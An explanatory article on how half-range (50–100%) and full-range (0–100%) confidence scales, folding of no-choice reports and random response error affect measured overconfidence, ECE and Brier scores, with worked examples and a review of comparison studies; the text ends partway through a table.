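# Half-range and full-range probability scales and measured overconfidence

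## The two scales and how overconfidence is calculated on each

People often express how sure they are as a probability. A weather forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain, or a student might say that a test answer is 90% likely to be right. Researchers have collected such statements from people for more than a century, and now collect them from AI models too. They can check the statements once the truth is known. People are overconfident if their probabilities are generally higher than the rate at which they are right, and underconfident if they are generally lower.

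The number a respondent gives depends partly on the scale. With a half-range scale, respondents choose one of two answers and then rate their confidence in it from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). A full-range scale runs from 0% to 100% and may or may not follow a choice. Studies with different formats have found different amounts of overconfidence, so it matters what respondents did and how the researcher calculated a score from their numbers.

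### Four ways to ask one question

*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989), which compares respondents in China, Japan and the United States, gives a typical question from this field: which is farther north, London or New York? Suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer is London, which is correct. A researcher could collect that belief in four ways.

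| Format | What the respondent does | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Choose, then 50–100 | Picks a city, then gives the probability that the pick is right, from 50% to 100% | London, 80% |
| Choose, then 0–100 | Picks a city, then gives the probability that the pick is right, from 0% to 100% | London, 80% |
| No choice, 0–100 | Picks nothing, and gives the probability that a stated answer ("New York") is right | 20% |
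| Every option | Gives each city a probability, with a total of 100% | London 80%, New York 20% |

The formats that begin with a pick follow a choice-then-confidence protocol. The format with a stated answer follows a no-choice protocol.

"Full-range" can refer to two formats, and studies often don't distinguish them. In one, respondents choose an answer and then rate the probability that it is correct from 0 to 100%. In the other, they make no choice and rate an answer supplied by the researcher. A rating of 20% would be strange after a choice, because it implies that the other answer is the better pick. Without a choice, it means the respondent is fairly confident that the supplied answer is wrong. Averages also have different meanings in the two formats. A mean of 60% after choices describes people who are moderately sure of their answers. Without choices, the same mean describes people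 who lean slightly towards accepting what they read, though they might be very sure or very unsure of each item. Readers therefore can't interpret the results of a paper that reports only "a 0–100 scale" without also knowing whether respondents chose an answer first.

When there are two options and the total must be 100%, the every-option format collects no more information than the no-choice format, because one number fixes the other. With three or more options, it does collect more. Requiring a total of 100% also matters more in that case, because people's unprompted probabilities usually add up to about 100% for two exclusive options but often add up to well above it for three or more. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* discusses this pattern. Respondents do not always spread their probabilities across the options. *Calibration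 of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the field, describes a classroom exam in which 20 students gave probabilities to all four options of each question. In 77% of responses, the student put everything on one option, and 98.7% of those answers were correct.

### The chance floor

When someone picks the answer they think most likely from k options, exactly one of which is right, their confidence in it should be at least 1/k, because the probabilities of the options add up to 1. This minimum, called the chance floor, is 50% with two options and 25% with four. An open question such as "What is absinthe?" has no list of options, so its floor is near zero. A respondent can offer a best guess and reasonably think it only 5% likely to be right. Lichtenstein and colleagues state that responses range from 1/k to 1 after a choice among k alternatives and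 from 0 to 1 for an open question.

The half-range scale starts at 50% because that is the lowest probability a respondent can give to the more likely of two options, so it does not suit questions with more options. If a respondent gives the four options of a question probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, their confidence in their best pick is 40%. On a scale that starts at 50%, they have to overstate it by at least ten percentage points, and the researcher would then record overconfidence that the scale produced.

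No-choice reports have no such floor. A respondent who is certain that the stated answer is wrong should say 0%.

### Where the half-range convention came from

The half-range scale became the usual one in research on general knowledge during the 1970s, though people had used it earlier. In 1962 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave students and clinicians 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients. He asked them to decide whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons, and to state the probability, from one half upwards, that they were right. In 1957 Joe Adams had flashed words at people and asked for their confidence from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, which suited an open question. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, later researchers cited neither line of work, and almost nothing more appeared for over ten years.

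Interest returned with decision analysis, which uses experts' probabilities in formal models of a choice, and American defence agencies paid for much of the research. In 1973 Hazard and Peterson gave 50 two-option questions to 40 members of the armed forces studying at the Defense Intelligence School. One question was whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Respondents chose an answer, then gave a probability of at least one half that it was correct, and they were substantially overconfident. Lichtenstein gave the same questions to 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, and Phillips and Wright ran a similar study with new questions and British undergraduates. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted the results together and found them remarkably similar for such different groups.

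In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) printed in full the short instructions they had also used in earlier work, including their much-cited 1977 study. Respondents had to mark A or B even when completely unsure, and then write a number from .5 to 1.0. The instructions ruled out anything lower "because you should always be picking the alternative that you think is more likely". A longer version, given to about half of the 71 respondents, added that a number below .5 would mean "you goofed the first step". The restriction followed from the logic of the two-option choice and gave every respondent the same easily explained task, but it also meant that researchers could not tell from the data whether a respondent had second thoughts after choosing.

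Full-range studies continued alongside half-range ones. Fischhoff and Beyth, for instance, asked 150 Israeli students for the probability of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and Russia. But Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, described choosing between two answers and then rating confidence from .5 to 1.0 as the paradigmatic task in studies of overconfidence.

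### Calibration and the overconfidence score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers given those probabilities are right. If a well-calibrated person gives 70% to many answers, about 70% of them are right. A single wrong answer at 70% is not evidence of bad calibration. To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts the stated probabilities into bins (such as 60% to 69%) and plots the proportion of right answers in each bin against the bin's mean stated probability. If calibration is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal. When people choose an answer and then state their confidence in it, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

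These curves need a lot of answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a forecaster who said 20% when the correct probability was 35%, and 80% when it was 70%. In preliminary results, this forecaster had up to a one-in-two chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test.

The overconfidence score compresses the comparison into one number:

overconfidence score = mean confidence in the chosen answers − proportion of them that were right

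A negative score means underconfidence. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, men and women both had an overconfidence score of +0.10 on 200 general-knowledge questions. Men gave a mean confidence of 0.76 and got 66% right, while women gave 0.72 and got 62% right.

A score of +0.10 on 200 questions can be read in two ways. It can be read as overestimation, because the respondent's probabilities add up to 20 more right answers than the respondent achieved. It can also be read as overprecision, because the respondent was, on average, too sure of each answer. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy object that the most popular research design confounds the two. Their objection is fair, and it applies whichever scale is used, because both quantities come from the same numbers.

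The score also hides errors that cancel. To explain calibration to their respondents, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invented two people, Paul and Baruch, who each answered 100 questions. Both said 50% thirty times and 100% twenty times, and they matched at every level in between. Paul was right on exactly half of his 50% answers, 60% of his 60% answers and so on up to all of his 100% answers. Baruch was right on 60% of the answers he had called guesses and on only 80% of those he had called certain. The counts in their tables give these results:

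| Measure | Paul | Baruch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Proportion right | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence score | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.12 |
| Mean confidence when right, minus mean confidence when wrong | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Brier score | 0.1665 | 0.2085 |

Baruch's overconfidence score is as good as Paul's because his underconfidence at the bottom of the scale offsets his overconfidence at the top. Their scores differ on the other three measures.

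### Expected calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |proportion right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

The bars remove the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling as they do in the overconfidence score. Baruch's ECE of 0.12 means that, for a typical answer, his confidence was 12 percentage points away from his accuracy at that level. Machine-learning researchers often use ECE. Psychologists had a similar measure by 1961, when Adams and Adams proposed a "mean absolute discrepancy score". Later psychologists more often squared the gaps before averaging, which puts more weight on large ones. Either way, the result depends on where the researcher draws the bins and doesn't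 show the direction of the gaps. An ECE of 0.12 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A person who answers 72% of questions correctly and says 72% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The simplest measure, used in the table, is mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong, which Yates and colleagues call the slope. Another, from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is based on how far the proportion right in each bin lies from the overall proportion right. *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment* (Yaniv, Yates and Smith, 1991) builds on Murphy's index to produce one that can be interpreted as the percentage of variance the judge accounts for.

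The Brier score takes in both skills. For each answer, let f be the stated probability and d the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened (here, if the answer was right) and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = mean of (f − d)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Someone who picks between two options at random and always says 50% scores 0.25, since every answer contributes (0.5)² whether it is right or wrong. Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts when reports fall into a fixed set of values:

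Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − discrimination

Here p is the overall proportion right, the calibration error is the weighted mean of the squared gaps, and discrimination is Murphy's index. Paul and Baruch both have a p of 0.72, so the first term is 0.2016 for each. Paul has no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.0351. Baruch has a calibration error of 0.0180 and a discrimination of 0.0111. More than half of the difference between their Brier scores therefore comes from discrimination, even though the example was meant to teach calibration.

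Real groups can also have similar Brier scores but different levels of overconfidence. Yates and colleagues compared 62 Chinese and 44 American respondents on 29 shared questions, using a half-range scale. Their Brier scores were 0.2258 and 0.2204, respectively. The typical Chinese respondent had an overconfidence score of 0.134, compared with 0.072 for the typical American, but offset this with better discrimination. Neither group did much better than the 0.25 that a person gets by guessing, and 29% of the Chinese and 36% of the American respondents did no better than that.

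Two versions of the Brier score are in use, so readers need to know which one a study reports. The formula above scores a single event, and *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) defines the score this way. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for all the options. On a two-option question the two squared errors are equal, so the original version is exactly twice as large, and someone who always guesses and says 50% scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. The score also depends on the number of options. Someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time gets a single-event score of 0.1875 for the chosen answers, which looks better than the 0.25 for guessing between two but reflects no more knowledge.

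### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. This hard-easy effect already appears in Oskamp's data. In their first session, his undergraduates were right on 70% of all the profiles, with a mean confidence of 0.78. On the profiles he had classed as easy, they were right 87% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.83. In 16 experiments and sub-experiments with two-option questions and half-range scales, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that average confidence rose with the proportion right, with a correlation of 0.91, but only from 0.65 to 0.86 while accuracy rose from 43% to 92%.

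In two-option studies, overconfidence changes to underconfidence when respondents get about 75% of the questions right. Juslin and colleagues argue that much of this pattern has statistical causes, and part of their argument depends only on the chance floor. If confidence cannot go below 0.5, the overconfidence score cannot be negative when respondents get half of the questions right, and it cannot be positive when they get every question right. Between these extremes, the range of possible scores depends on accuracy and on the floor. At 60% right, it runs from −0.10 to +0.40 for two-option questions, from −0.35 to +0.40 for four-option questions, and from about −0.60 to +0.40 for open questions. A hard two-option test thus leaves little room for underconfidence to appear, so comparing its score with that of a test in another format calls for caution.

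### Folding no-choice reports

No-choice reports don't include a chosen answer, so the overconfidence score can't be applied to them directly. Researchers usually solve this by folding the reports. If the respondent gives the stated answer a probability above 50%, the researcher treats it as the chosen answer and keeps the number as the confidence. If the reported probability r is below 50%, the researcher treats the other answer as chosen, with confidence 100% − r. Lichtenstein and colleagues used this rule to calculate the percentage correct in full-range studies. They gave the example of someone who reports a 10% chance of rain, who is in effect correct if it doesn't rain.

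Suppose a respondent gives these four reports:

| Stated answer is in fact | Report | Implied choice | Folded confidence | Choice right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | Stated answer | 0.9 | Yes |
| False | 0.2 | Other answer | 0.8 | Yes |
| False | 0.7 | Stated answer | 0.7 | No |
| True | 0.4 | Other answer | 0.6 | No |

Folded confidence averages 0.75 and two of the four implied choices are right, so the overconfidence score is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, which is large.

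Without folding, the gap is only 0.05, because the four raw reports average 0.55 and half of the stated answers are true. This gap measures a lean towards saying "true", meaning that the respondent gave the stated answers slightly too much probability on average. It does not measure overconfidence as the score defines it.

The error on each item is r − d, where d is 1 if the stated answer is true and 0 if it is false. Folding doesn't change the error when r is above one half, but reverses its sign when r is below one half, because (1 − r) − (1 − d) = −(r − d). The unfolded gap therefore adds the errors from the two halves of the scale, while the overconfidence score subtracts the lower-half errors from the upper-half errors. In the example, the upper-half errors are −0.1 and +0.7, which total +0.6, and the lower-half errors are +0.2 and −0.6, which total −0.4. Dividing by the four items gives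 an unfolded gap of (0.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0.05 and an overconfidence score of (0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25.

The Brier score is the same on both scales, because folding can change only the sign of an error, and squaring removes the sign. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.225 before and after folding. So comparing the two scores is a useful check for mistakes in the conversion.

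Researchers use the term "overconfidence" for both ways of reading full-range data. *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments* (Budescu and Johnson, 2011) gives both definitions. On the more common one, which matches the folded score, a judge is overconfident when reports are too extreme, meaning that reports above 0.5 are too high and reports below 0.5 are too low. On the other, which matches the unfolded gap, a judge is overconfident whenever the event is less likely than reported, anywhere on the scale.

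Weather forecasts show why one might want to use both scales. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1951 study in which eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow that were too high over most of the scale. They suggest that the forecasters may have been hedging, since the public forgives a false warning of rain more readily than a missed one. In a 1962 study, the forecasters' low probabilities were too low and their high ones too high. Folding shows the 1962 pattern as overconfidence but can hide the 1951 pattern completely. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on days when it rains 70% of the time, and 20% on an equal number of days when it rains 10% of the time. After folding, every forecast has 80% confidence. The implied choices are right 70% of the time on the first set of days and 90% on the second, or 80% overall, so both the overconfidence score and the ECE are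 zero. Without folding, the forecaster overstates the chance of rain by ten percentage points on both sets of days, and the ECE is 0.10.

A report of exactly 50% does not show which answer the respondent would choose. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted half of these reports as right, assuming that respondents forced to choose would have picked at random. Each such report then has a confidence and an accuracy of 0.5, so it adds no overconfidence but still pulls the average towards zero. Under a choice-then-confidence protocol, respondents must pick an answer, and their picks can turn out better or worse than chance. Baruch, for example, was right on 60% of his supposed guesses. The two treatments can therefore give different scores for people with the same knowledge. The difference may not be small, since Yates found that people tended to report 0.5 whenever they felt they knew little about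 an event.

Folding works only for no-choice reports on questions with exactly two possible answers. If a respondent gives 20% to one stated option out of four, the other three share 80%, and we can't tell which of them the respondent would have chosen. If a respondent has picked London and then writes 30%, changing the record to New York at 70% overrides the respondent's choice.

Folding also assumes that a person who gives one answer 20% would have given the other 80%. The probabilities people give for two options usually do add up to 100%. But *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* raises the possibility that a request for numbers makes people think of the formal rules of probability, so their numbers add up even when their feelings of certainty do not. In several experiments, some changes affected non-numerical measures of certainty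 but not numerical probabilities. This hardly matters for scoring the reported numbers, but it matters more for anyone who treats the folded figure as how sure the respondent would have felt after choosing an answer.

The wording of the item can violate the assumption more directly. A report of 20% for "Absinthe is a precious stone" folds into 80% confidence that the statement is false. This amounts to 80% confidence that absinthe is a liqueur only if the respondent knew that those were the only two possibilities. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) treated judging a single statement and judging a pair as separate tasks. Their participants first rated their confidence in many general-knowledge statements one at a time, then rated the same statements in pairs, knowing that one of each pair was true and the other false. The normative model of how confidence should change when a statement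 is paired with a known alternative did not describe what the participants did.

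## Choosing the range: what direct comparisons found

Studies that use different scales usually also use different questions and people, so a gap between their overconfidence scores may have little to do with the scale. Direct comparisons avoid most of this problem by asking similar groups the same kind of question in different formats. Psychologists call the finding that the same beliefs yield different over- or underconfidence in different formats "format dependence".

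The comparisons below mostly favour the half-range scale, but on different measures. Some researchers measured overconfidence, while others measured calibration or the Brier score, and a scale can do well on one of these and badly on another. In some studies, participants chose an answer before using the full-range scale, and in others they used the scale instead of choosing.

### Full-range scales without a choice

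Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, used three methods to collect people's probabilities about basketball games and general-knowledge items. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, takes from their paper the name "No Choice-100" for a task in which people rate one specific answer from 0 to 1 without choosing. Merkle contrasts it with "Choice-50", the half-range task. The third method was presumably a choice followed by the 0–100% scale, since that is the other combination the names allow.

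Ronis and Yates report that one method gave people an irrelevant cue, which raised their confidence and overconfidence and made their calibration worse. This was most likely the no-choice method, in which the researcher has to name one of the teams to ask for a single probability about a game. The naming has nothing to do with which team will win, and respondents who pick the winner themselves get no such cue. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, also cite the 1987 experiment as evidence that people are less overconfident when they have to make an explicit choice, which is consistent with the cue coming from the no-choice method. Still, this explanation is inferred from two summaries of the results, not from a description of the procedure.

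Naming one answer in the question could raise measured overconfidence. Suppose someone knows nothing about two teams and would give each a 50% chance of winning. When asked how likely the visitors are to win, they think about the visitors and say 60%. Folding turns this into a choice of the visitors with 60% confidence. Over many such games the choice is right half of the time, so the overconfidence score is +0.10. The same pull towards the named answer lowers folded confidence when someone already thinks the visitors will lose. If their report moves from 30% to 40%, their folded confidence drops from 70% to 60%. A general pull of this kind would therefore inflate overconfidence mainly on questions about which people know little.

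*Confidence and Accuracy*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Nemestothy, 2024), cites the 1987 experiment for the opposite conclusion, that the full-range method gives more accurate calibration, and treats it as contradicting later studies. But the thesis describes the full-range method for two-option questions as one in which the researcher selects an answer in advance and the respondent rates it from 0 to 1. If that is the method with the irrelevant cue, Ronis and Yates found that it made calibration worse. The citation could be correct only for a full-range scale used after the respondent has chosen an answer, which is a different comparison.

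In the same experiment, whether people seemed to judge general knowledge or basketball games better depended on the measure. They answered general-knowledge questions correctly more often than they picked the winner of a game, and their probabilities for those questions were more accurate overall. But they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated on general knowledge, and their probabilities had more scatter, meaning variation unrelated to whether they were right.

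Ronis and Yates also found that people who were confident about general knowledge tended to be confident about basketball. Other aspects of their judgement were much less consistent across the two subjects. The consistency in confidence is a reason for caution about small comparisons in which each group uses a different scale, because a few habitually confident people in one group could create a difference that looks like an effect of the scale.

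Sieck and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 184 psychology students at Ohio State University. The students answered 30 questions about personal finance, such as which type of car insurance covers damage to your own car in an accident you caused. One group chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. A second group made no choice but gave each answer a probability from 0% to 100%, and were told that the two should add up to 100%. For this group, the researchers treated the answer with the higher probability as the choice. Two more groups rated each answer as if it were the only one on offer, and one of these groups chose an answer first.

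The half-range group had lower mean confidence than the group that split 100% between the answers. Across all four groups, people who made a choice also had lower overconfidence scores. If the groups were about the same size, the published test statistics imply a reduction of about four percentage points. About three of those points came from a higher proportion of right answers, so lower confidence accounts for only part of the reduction.

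Some of the extra right answers may come from the scoring. When a respondent in a no-choice group gave both answers the same probability, Sieck and colleagues picked one at random as the respondent's choice, whereas respondents who had to choose could follow a slight leaning toward one answer.

The average also hides a difference in how the two scales responded to difficulty. Half of each student's questions had a plausible wrong answer and half a less plausible one. Sieck and colleagues expressed the effect of this change in standard deviations of the students' individual differences:

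| Effect of the plausibility of the wrong answer on | Choose, then 50–100 | No choice, both answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Proportion right | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.58 | 0.21 |

In the half-range group, confidence barely changed when the questions got harder, while accuracy fell a good deal. The half-range scale therefore came with less overconfidence on average but a stronger hard-easy effect. Part of this contrast arises because the no-choice group was, oddly, about four points less accurate than the other groups on the easier questions. I would not rely much on the contrast, but it does mean that the size of a gap between the scales can depend on how hard the questions are.

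The belief is easiest to hold constant when the questions are about quantities, because someone who is unsure of the population of Burma still has a rough sense of which figures are likely, and a researcher can ask about it in several ways. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reproduces such a comparison from Juslin and Persson (2002). The overconfidence score was close to zero when participants made a forced choice and used a 50–100% scale, but there was marginal overconfidence when they made no choice and used a 0–100% scale. The response-error model that Juslin, Olsson and Björkman proposed in 1997 also predicts more overconfidence on the full-range scale.

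The half-range scale does not always give a score near zero. Yates and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 study, in which people's mean confidence on general-knowledge questions was 72.4% but they got only 63.8% right, an overconfidence score of about +0.09. Overconfidence depends on the questions and the respondents, so a comparison like Juslin and Persson's can help estimate the gap between formats, but not the score to expect from either one.

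### What a better Brier score can and cannot show

Nemestothy compared the Brier scores of 232 participants who answered two-option general-knowledge questions using a half-range scale, a full-range scale or a new "dual-opposite" scale, which runs from 100% down to 50% and back up to 100%. Some participants were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the rest came from a personal network of students, friends and family. The half-range scale produced better Brier scores than the full-range scale. The dual-opposite scale made them neither better nor worse.

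Nemestothy suspected that the zero on the full-range scale was a problem and designed the dual-opposite scale to remove it. On the full-range scale, the researcher names one answer, and a respondent who is certain of the other has to answer 0%, which looks like a lack of confidence. On the dual-opposite scale, certainty about either answer is 100%. If the zero were the main problem with the full-range scale, removing it should have helped. The study detected no improvement, which counts slightly against that explanation, although it could have missed a small benefit.

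The Brier score fairly compares a half-range scale with a no-choice scale because folding leaves it unchanged. Two people who hold the same beliefs and report them accurately get the same score, whichever scale each uses. If two groups' scores differ, the groups differed in what they knew or in how they reported it, but this does not mean that one group was less overconfident.

Overconfidence has surprisingly little effect on the Brier score. Suppose a group has an overconfidence score of c, and we subtract c from every report, ignoring any that would fall off the scale. The overconfidence disappears, and the Brier score improves by exactly c²:

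mean of (f − c − d)² = mean of (f − d)² − c²

Here f is the stated confidence and d is the outcome. Removing an overconfidence score of 0.04 in this way would improve the Brier score by only 0.0016, and removing a score of 0.10 would improve it by 0.01. For comparison, a person who guesses and always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Differences in knowledge and discrimination can easily hide the effect of small differences in overconfidence. For example, the Chinese and American respondents studied by Yates and colleagues had similar Brier scores despite their different levels of overconfidence.

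Careless use of the scale could also give the half-range group an advantage. Suppose respondents think about each question but then click at random on the confidence scale. If they choose an answer first and get 70% of the questions right, random clicks between 50% and 100% give an expected Brier score of about 0.23. On a no-choice scale, the click is the only record of what they think, so random clicks between 0% and 100% give about 0.33. The half-range respondents score better because their choices record some of their knowledge, even though their confidence reports are just as worthless. Nemestothy's result is consistent with better judgements of confidence, but also with this kind of carelessness.

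### Full-range scales after a choice

If people choose an answer and then use a 0–100% scale literally to rate the chance that it is correct, they should be right on about 20% of the answers they rate at 20%, even though they chose those answers.

Weber and Brewer (2003), in *The effect of judgment type and confidence scale on confidence-accuracy calibration*, compared the two scales using memory for faces. In some judgements, people classified a single face as old (seen before) or new, and in others they picked the old face from a pair. According to Nemestothy, 48 people took part, and after each decision they clicked a button to give their confidence in steps of ten percentage points, from either 50% or 0% up to 100%.

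Calibration was better on the half-range scale. On the full-range scale, higher confidence went with higher accuracy only between 50% and 100%. Participants evidently did not use lower ratings, such as 10% and 40%, to distinguish decisions that were almost certainly wrong from those that were only somewhat doubtful.

Calibration also depended on the kind of decision. It was good for single faces, though better when people said they had seen the face than when they said they hadn't. With pairs, people were markedly underconfident. A format that lowered reported confidence would have made this underconfidence worse, so such formats aren't always an improvement.

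Using a full-range scale after people choose an answer can make their overconfidence score look better while making their calibration worse. Suppose a group answers 100 questions on a half-range scale. They say 50% for 50 answers, of which 25 are right, and 90% for the other 50, of which 40 are right. On a full-range scale, the same people choose the same answers, but for 20 of the guesses they had rated 50%, they now say 20%, perhaps because a low number seems a natural way to express ignorance. Half of those 20 guesses are right, as before.

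| Measure | Choose, then 50–100 | Choose, then 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Proportion right | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Overconfidence score | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.228 |

The overconfidence score moves closer to zero because the low reports offset the excessive confidence in the 90% answers, which has not decreased. The expected calibration error more than doubles, and the Brier score gets worse. A researcher who reported only the overconfidence score would conclude that the full-range scale had worked better.

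Schoenherr and Petrusic's 2015 study also seems to favour the half-range scale. Nemestothy reports that they attributed the "poorest calibration" to the full-range method, but does not say whether their participants chose an answer first. In 1994, Baranski and Petrusic had participants choose an answer first, then gave them a 0–100% scale so that they could report suspected errors. Nemestothy notes that this study had no half-range group for comparison.

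### The much larger effect of asking for an interval

Researchers can also ask people for a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the true value, a method called interval production. The difference between the half-range and full-range scales is small compared with the overconfidence this method produces. In the comparison that Hansson and colleagues reproduce, the same beliefs gave scores near zero on the half-range scale, marginal overconfidence on the full-range scale, and extreme overconfidence when people produced intervals. Hansson and colleagues note that when people give intervals they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside.

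Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) had earlier compared interval production with questions about one end of a distribution, such as the probability that Burma has more than 75 million people. An interval has two ends, so the tasks differed in more than the form of the answer. To remove this difference, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students each produce 120 intervals for country populations, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%, and had another 20 students rate the probability that each of those intervals contained the true figure, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The extreme overconfidence practically disappeared when people rated intervals instead of producing them. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments with the same pattern.

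Hansson and colleagues explain this with a model in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Someone asked about Burma might remember the populations of four other Asian countries. The share of those four that falls inside a given interval is a fairly good estimate of the probability that Burma's population does too. But the four values tend to be less spread out than the full set, and they are often centred too high or too low. In their simulations, intervals based on four remembered cases and meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value contained it only 34% of the time.

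The students who rated the intervals used a full-range scale without first choosing an answer. This format does slightly worse than the half-range scale in other comparisons, but here it removed nearly all of a much larger bias. In the simulations, Hansson and colleagues compared the mean probability with the proportion of intervals that contained the true value. This difference, the unfolded gap, can be small even when individual ratings are poorly calibrated, because ratings that are too high can cancel ratings that are too low.

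### The results by format and measure

The table sorts the comparisons by what the full-range respondents did and by what the researchers measured.

| Comparison | Full-range task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronis and Yates, basketball and general knowledge | No choice | Overconfidence | Higher without a choice than with one |
| Sieck and colleagues, personal finance | No choice, both answers rated | Overconfidence | Lower in the groups that made a choice |
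| Juslin and Persson, quantities | No choice | Overconfidence | Near zero on half-range, marginal on full-range |
| Nemestothy, general knowledge | Described as no choice | Brier score | Better on half-range |
| Weber and Brewer, faces | After a choice | Calibration | Better on half-range |
| Schoenherr and Petrusic | Not clear from Nemestothy's account | Calibration | Poorest on full-range |

Sorted this way, the results disagree much less than Nemestothy's review suggests. The supposed conflict depended on the claim that Ronis and Yates favoured the full-range scale, but they most likely found the opposite for the no-choice version. No comparison in the table shows the full-range scale doing better on the measure used in that study.

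The agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the studies did not all test the same thing. Replacing a half-range scale with a no-choice scale changes the range and removes the choice, so any difference in overconfidence could come from either change, or from which answer the researcher names. Weber and Brewer kept the choice and changed only the range, but they studied faces and their finding was about calibration, so we can't infer from it how much the range alone would change the overconfidence score on general-knowledge questions.

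Differences in difficulty also make the results hard to combine, and changing the range doesn't solve this problem. Merkle shows mathematically that a hard-easy effect should appear on both scales under almost all realistic conditions. In his model, a person's report is a well-calibrated inner probability t plus random error, and the effect appears whenever the error variance is smaller than the average of t(1 − t). If inner probabilities are spread evenly over the scale, that average is 0.167 for both the half-range and the no-choice task. Estimates of the error variance from real data are only 0.015 to 0.03.

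However, the effect means something slightly different in the two tasks. When people choose an answer first, a hard test is one on which they pick many wrong answers. For the no-choice task, Merkle compares the average report, without folding, with the proportion of statements that are true. A hard test is then one with few true statements, even if people know that the others are false. Merkle cites Wallsten's argument that this is an advantage of the no-choice task, because the experimenter controls how many statements are true. In a half-range task, the proportion of right answers also depends on what the respondents know.

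Separating the effect of the range from the effect of choosing an answer requires three groups that answer the same questions. One group chooses an answer and rates its probability from 50% to 100%, another chooses an answer and uses 0% to 100%, and the third rates a stated answer from 0% to 100%. A fourth group, rating a stated answer from 50% to 100%, would not be useful because people who thought the answer was false could not express that belief. Ronis and Yates's three methods probably followed this design. In their summary, the only difference between methods they single out is the harm done by the irrelevant cue, which is weak evidence that choosing an answer mattered more than extending the scale to 0%.

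## Separating random response error from overconfidence

People do not report their beliefs precisely. Someone who feels about 60% sure of an answer might write 70% today and 50% next week. Psychologists call this random difference between the probability a person holds and the number they report "response error". These errors often don't cancel out over many questions, so they can change the overconfidence score. They also affect half-range and no-choice reports differently, so the two formats can give different scores to people whose beliefs are identical and perfectly calibrated.

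### The response-error model

Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1997), in *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, used a model of this error to predict how scores would differ between formats. In its simplest form,

x = T + e

Here T is the probability the respondent holds, e is a random error that averages zero, and x is the report. If x would fall outside the scale, the respondent reports the nearest end. On a half-range scale, 0.4 becomes 0.5 and 1.1 becomes 1.0. On a full-range scale, only values below 0 or above 1 change, so 0.4 stays 0.4.

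The simple model also assumes that people's private beliefs are calibrated, so answers they consider 60% likely to be right are right 60% of the time. Real beliefs may not be calibrated, but under this assumption any overconfidence the model produces must come from random response error.

Suppose respondents think answer A is 60% likely to be right and answer B 40%, and random error is equally likely to raise or lower the probability they report by 0.2. On the half-range scale, they choose A and report either 0.8 or 0.5, because the scale doesn't go down to 0.4. Their mean confidence is 0.65 and they are right 60% of the time, so their overconfidence score is +0.05.

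In the no-choice format, the same people rate A on a full-range scale and report 0.8 or 0.4. Folding turns the 0.4 into a choice of B with 60% confidence, but B is right only 40% of the time. Mean confidence is now (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70, accuracy is (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.50, and the overconfidence score is +0.20. The errors cancel in the raw reports, which still average 0.6, the rate at which A is right, so the overconfidence appears only when the researcher folds them.

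If respondents instead hold a belief of 0.9, both formats give the same score. Respondents report either 0.7 or 1.0 (1.1 capped at the top of the scale), so their mean confidence is 0.85 and their score is −0.05. The table gives the scores for other beliefs, with the same error and with folded reports of exactly 0.5 counted as half right.

| Belief in the likelier answer | Score, choose then 50–100 | Score, no choice, folded |
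|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.10 |
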